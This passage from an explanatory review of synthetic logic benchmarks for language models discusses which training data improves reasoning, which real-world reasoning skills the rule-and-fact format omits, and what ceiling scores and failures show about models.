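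When the researchers trained the same model on satisfiability problems, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions holds, its outside average rose to 54.1. This gain was about three quarters of the gain from ScaleLogic after a similar amount of training, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the rule-and-fact format.

The kind of logic in the training problems also mattered. After about 100 training steps, problems with only if-then rules had raised the average score on outside tests by 2.3 points, compared with 6.3 for problems that also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all". With longer training, the average levelled off at around 52 with the if-then problems and reached 60.1 with the richest ones. A generator limited to chains like those in PrOntoQA may therefore produce poor training data, even if its problems are very deep.

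Within ScaleLogic itself, the models trained on the deepest problems fell to chance accuracy on problems about three times as deep as those in training.

#### Which problems make better training data?

Juran and colleagues studied a narrower question by comparing one kind of logic data with another. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 3,000 examples at a time. Their results show which data is better, but are weaker evidence of how much any of it improves on no training.

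Models trained on a mixture of the certified problems scored higher than models trained on FLD×2-style data, both on the FLD×2 test itself and on ModalBench, which tests reasoning about necessity and possibility. This held at every model size. The mixture also gave higher scores on ProverQA, except at the largest size. The FLD×2-style data gave higher scores on ProofWriter, largely because of the negation cue described in the previous section. Only some of the mixture's advantages remained with SmolLM2-1.7B, a model from another family.

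Little of that lead comes from the certificates. When the researchers kept the mixture but replaced its certified proof problems with ordinary ones, accuracy didn't change reliably on any test. Training on problems with more mandatory steps (an average of 5.8 rather than 2.5) also didn't reliably help once the researchers had balanced the label cue described in the previous section. The variety of problems in the mixture, including tasks in which the model checks a statement against a fully described world, seems to have mattered more.

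A model trained only on deep proofs wrongly answered "neutral" to half of the FLD×2 problems that had a proof, although it was as accurate as the other models when it gave a definite answer. Adding short proofs to the training data prevented these errors.

All of these comparisons trained models to predict labels, and most of the tests were other logic datasets, so they don't show whether the same mixtures would help with a tax return. Even training on real rules has mixed effects. *DeonticBench* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on its own training problems, and the model's best score on the hard airline cases rose from 16 to 60 percent, but its best score on the hard tax calculations stayed below 10 percent.

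### What the format leaves out

In a rule-and-fact problem, the program has already done much of what makes reasoning hard outside a benchmark. Six skills in particular get little or no exercise:

- Deciding which rules apply. RuleTaker's theories have at most 25 sentences, and their conditions use the same words as the facts. A tenant who wants to know whether a landlord may keep the deposit first has to find the right sections of state law, and then work out whether "normal wear" covers a stained carpet.
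- Interpreting ambiguous wording. If students under 25 travel free, does this include someone whose course starts next week? Generators try to avoid such questions, and when one slips through, as with "something" in FLD×2, it counts as a defect in the dataset.
- Recognising exceptions. A library charges for late returns, but most people would make an exception if the building was closed on the day the book was due, even if the policy doesn't mention it. Closed-world rules can include exceptions through conditions such as "not closed", but only those that someone has written down.
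- Weighing uncertain evidence. Ana is tall in the running example because F1 states it. A court may have one witness who remembers a tall woman and another who remembers a short one, and has to decide how far to trust each.
- Supplying missing premises. If a theory doesn't state that bees are animals, the correct answer to a question that depends on it may be "unknown". In conversation, the same answer would be unhelpful. A good reasoner fills in what everyone knows and asks about the rest.
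- Choosing what to prove. The benchmark supplies the query. A detective or a mathematician has to decide which statement is worth the effort before looking for a proof.

Other benchmarks cover some of these skills. *DeonticBench* tests the choice of rules, for example, though it still supplies the law and the question.

#### In defence of a narrow test

Designers of synthetic benchmarks can reply that the omissions are deliberate. A model might fail a housing case because it applied the wrong statute, misread a fact, made a faulty deduction or slipped in its arithmetic. A controlled test leaves only one of these possible causes. For this reason, bAbI's designers wanted each set of problems to point to a specific weakness, and Liu and colleagues likewise leave out domain knowledge so that memorised facts can't stand in for reasoning. On this view, objecting that RuleTaker has no ambiguous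 statutes misunderstands its purpose.

The reply is sound if the benchmark is used as a diagnostic test, but it doesn't justify calling the result a measure of general reasoning. That would require evidence that the isolated skill is also what limits models on other tasks, and it evidently wasn't what limited them on the housing cases.

The defence also assumes that deduction is a separate skill that a model can apply to any vocabulary. The renaming experiments show that this was false of models from before o1, which nearly lost the ability to apply the rules of Blocksworld when the familiar words were replaced. A test with invented words therefore did not isolate the skill those models used on ordinary text. The assumption is more reasonable for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

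### Can a ceiling score or a failure still tell us anything?

By late 2026, the best AI systems could do far harder deductions than these benchmarks contain. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that an AI system had proved the conjecture, an open problem in quantum computing theory, and that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. But in the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that Epoch AI had tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and miss the key findings.

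The two results are compatible. The conjecture was a precise statement that people had already judged worth proving, and a program could check the proof. Epoch AI's tasks also required judgement about what mattered, which isn't needed when the query is supplied. One theorem and one organisation's tasks can't establish that this explains the difference, but they show that strong deduction can coexist with weak research judgement.

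A benchmark can no longer rank models when nearly all of them score close to 100 percent. *HyperLogic* (2026) found that three frontier models differed by at most three points on five of seven existing reasoning benchmarks. On a 200-problem test, chance alone could produce a three-point difference between two equally good models that score around 97 percent. Harder problems can separate the models again. On *HyperLogic*'s own Chinese-language benchmark, seven models scored within 6 points of each other on the easier layer but were spread over 33 points on a harder one.

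A ceiling score can still help rule out explanations for failures on other tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved all 407 certified problems whose answer was "entailment" or "contradiction". If it later mishandles a short chain of clearly worded rules in a contract, the cause is probably not an inability to chain rules, and it makes sense to look first at how it read the text. The score also limits the plausible error rate. If a model makes no mistakes on n independent problems, then with 95 percent confidence its error rate on problems of that kind is below about 3/n. For 407 problems, this limit is about 0.7 percent, or seven errors per thousand problems.

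Such a test can also catch regressions. A developer can rerun it after making a model cheaper or retraining it for another purpose, and a fall from 99 to 90 percent would be a clear sign of damage. The developer also needs tests from other sources, because the Qwen model that imitated gold proofs scored higher on new ScaleLogic problems even as its other abilities collapsed.

Failures can be more informative than successes if the problem is sound. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved all the long certified problems, so gpt-oss-120b's failure on most of them suggests a weakness in that model, at least on long proofs in that format. A model's failure on Mystery Blocksworld is harder to interpret, because the cause could be the planning or the strange words. If the model solves the ordinary version of the same problem, the difficulty lies in the words.
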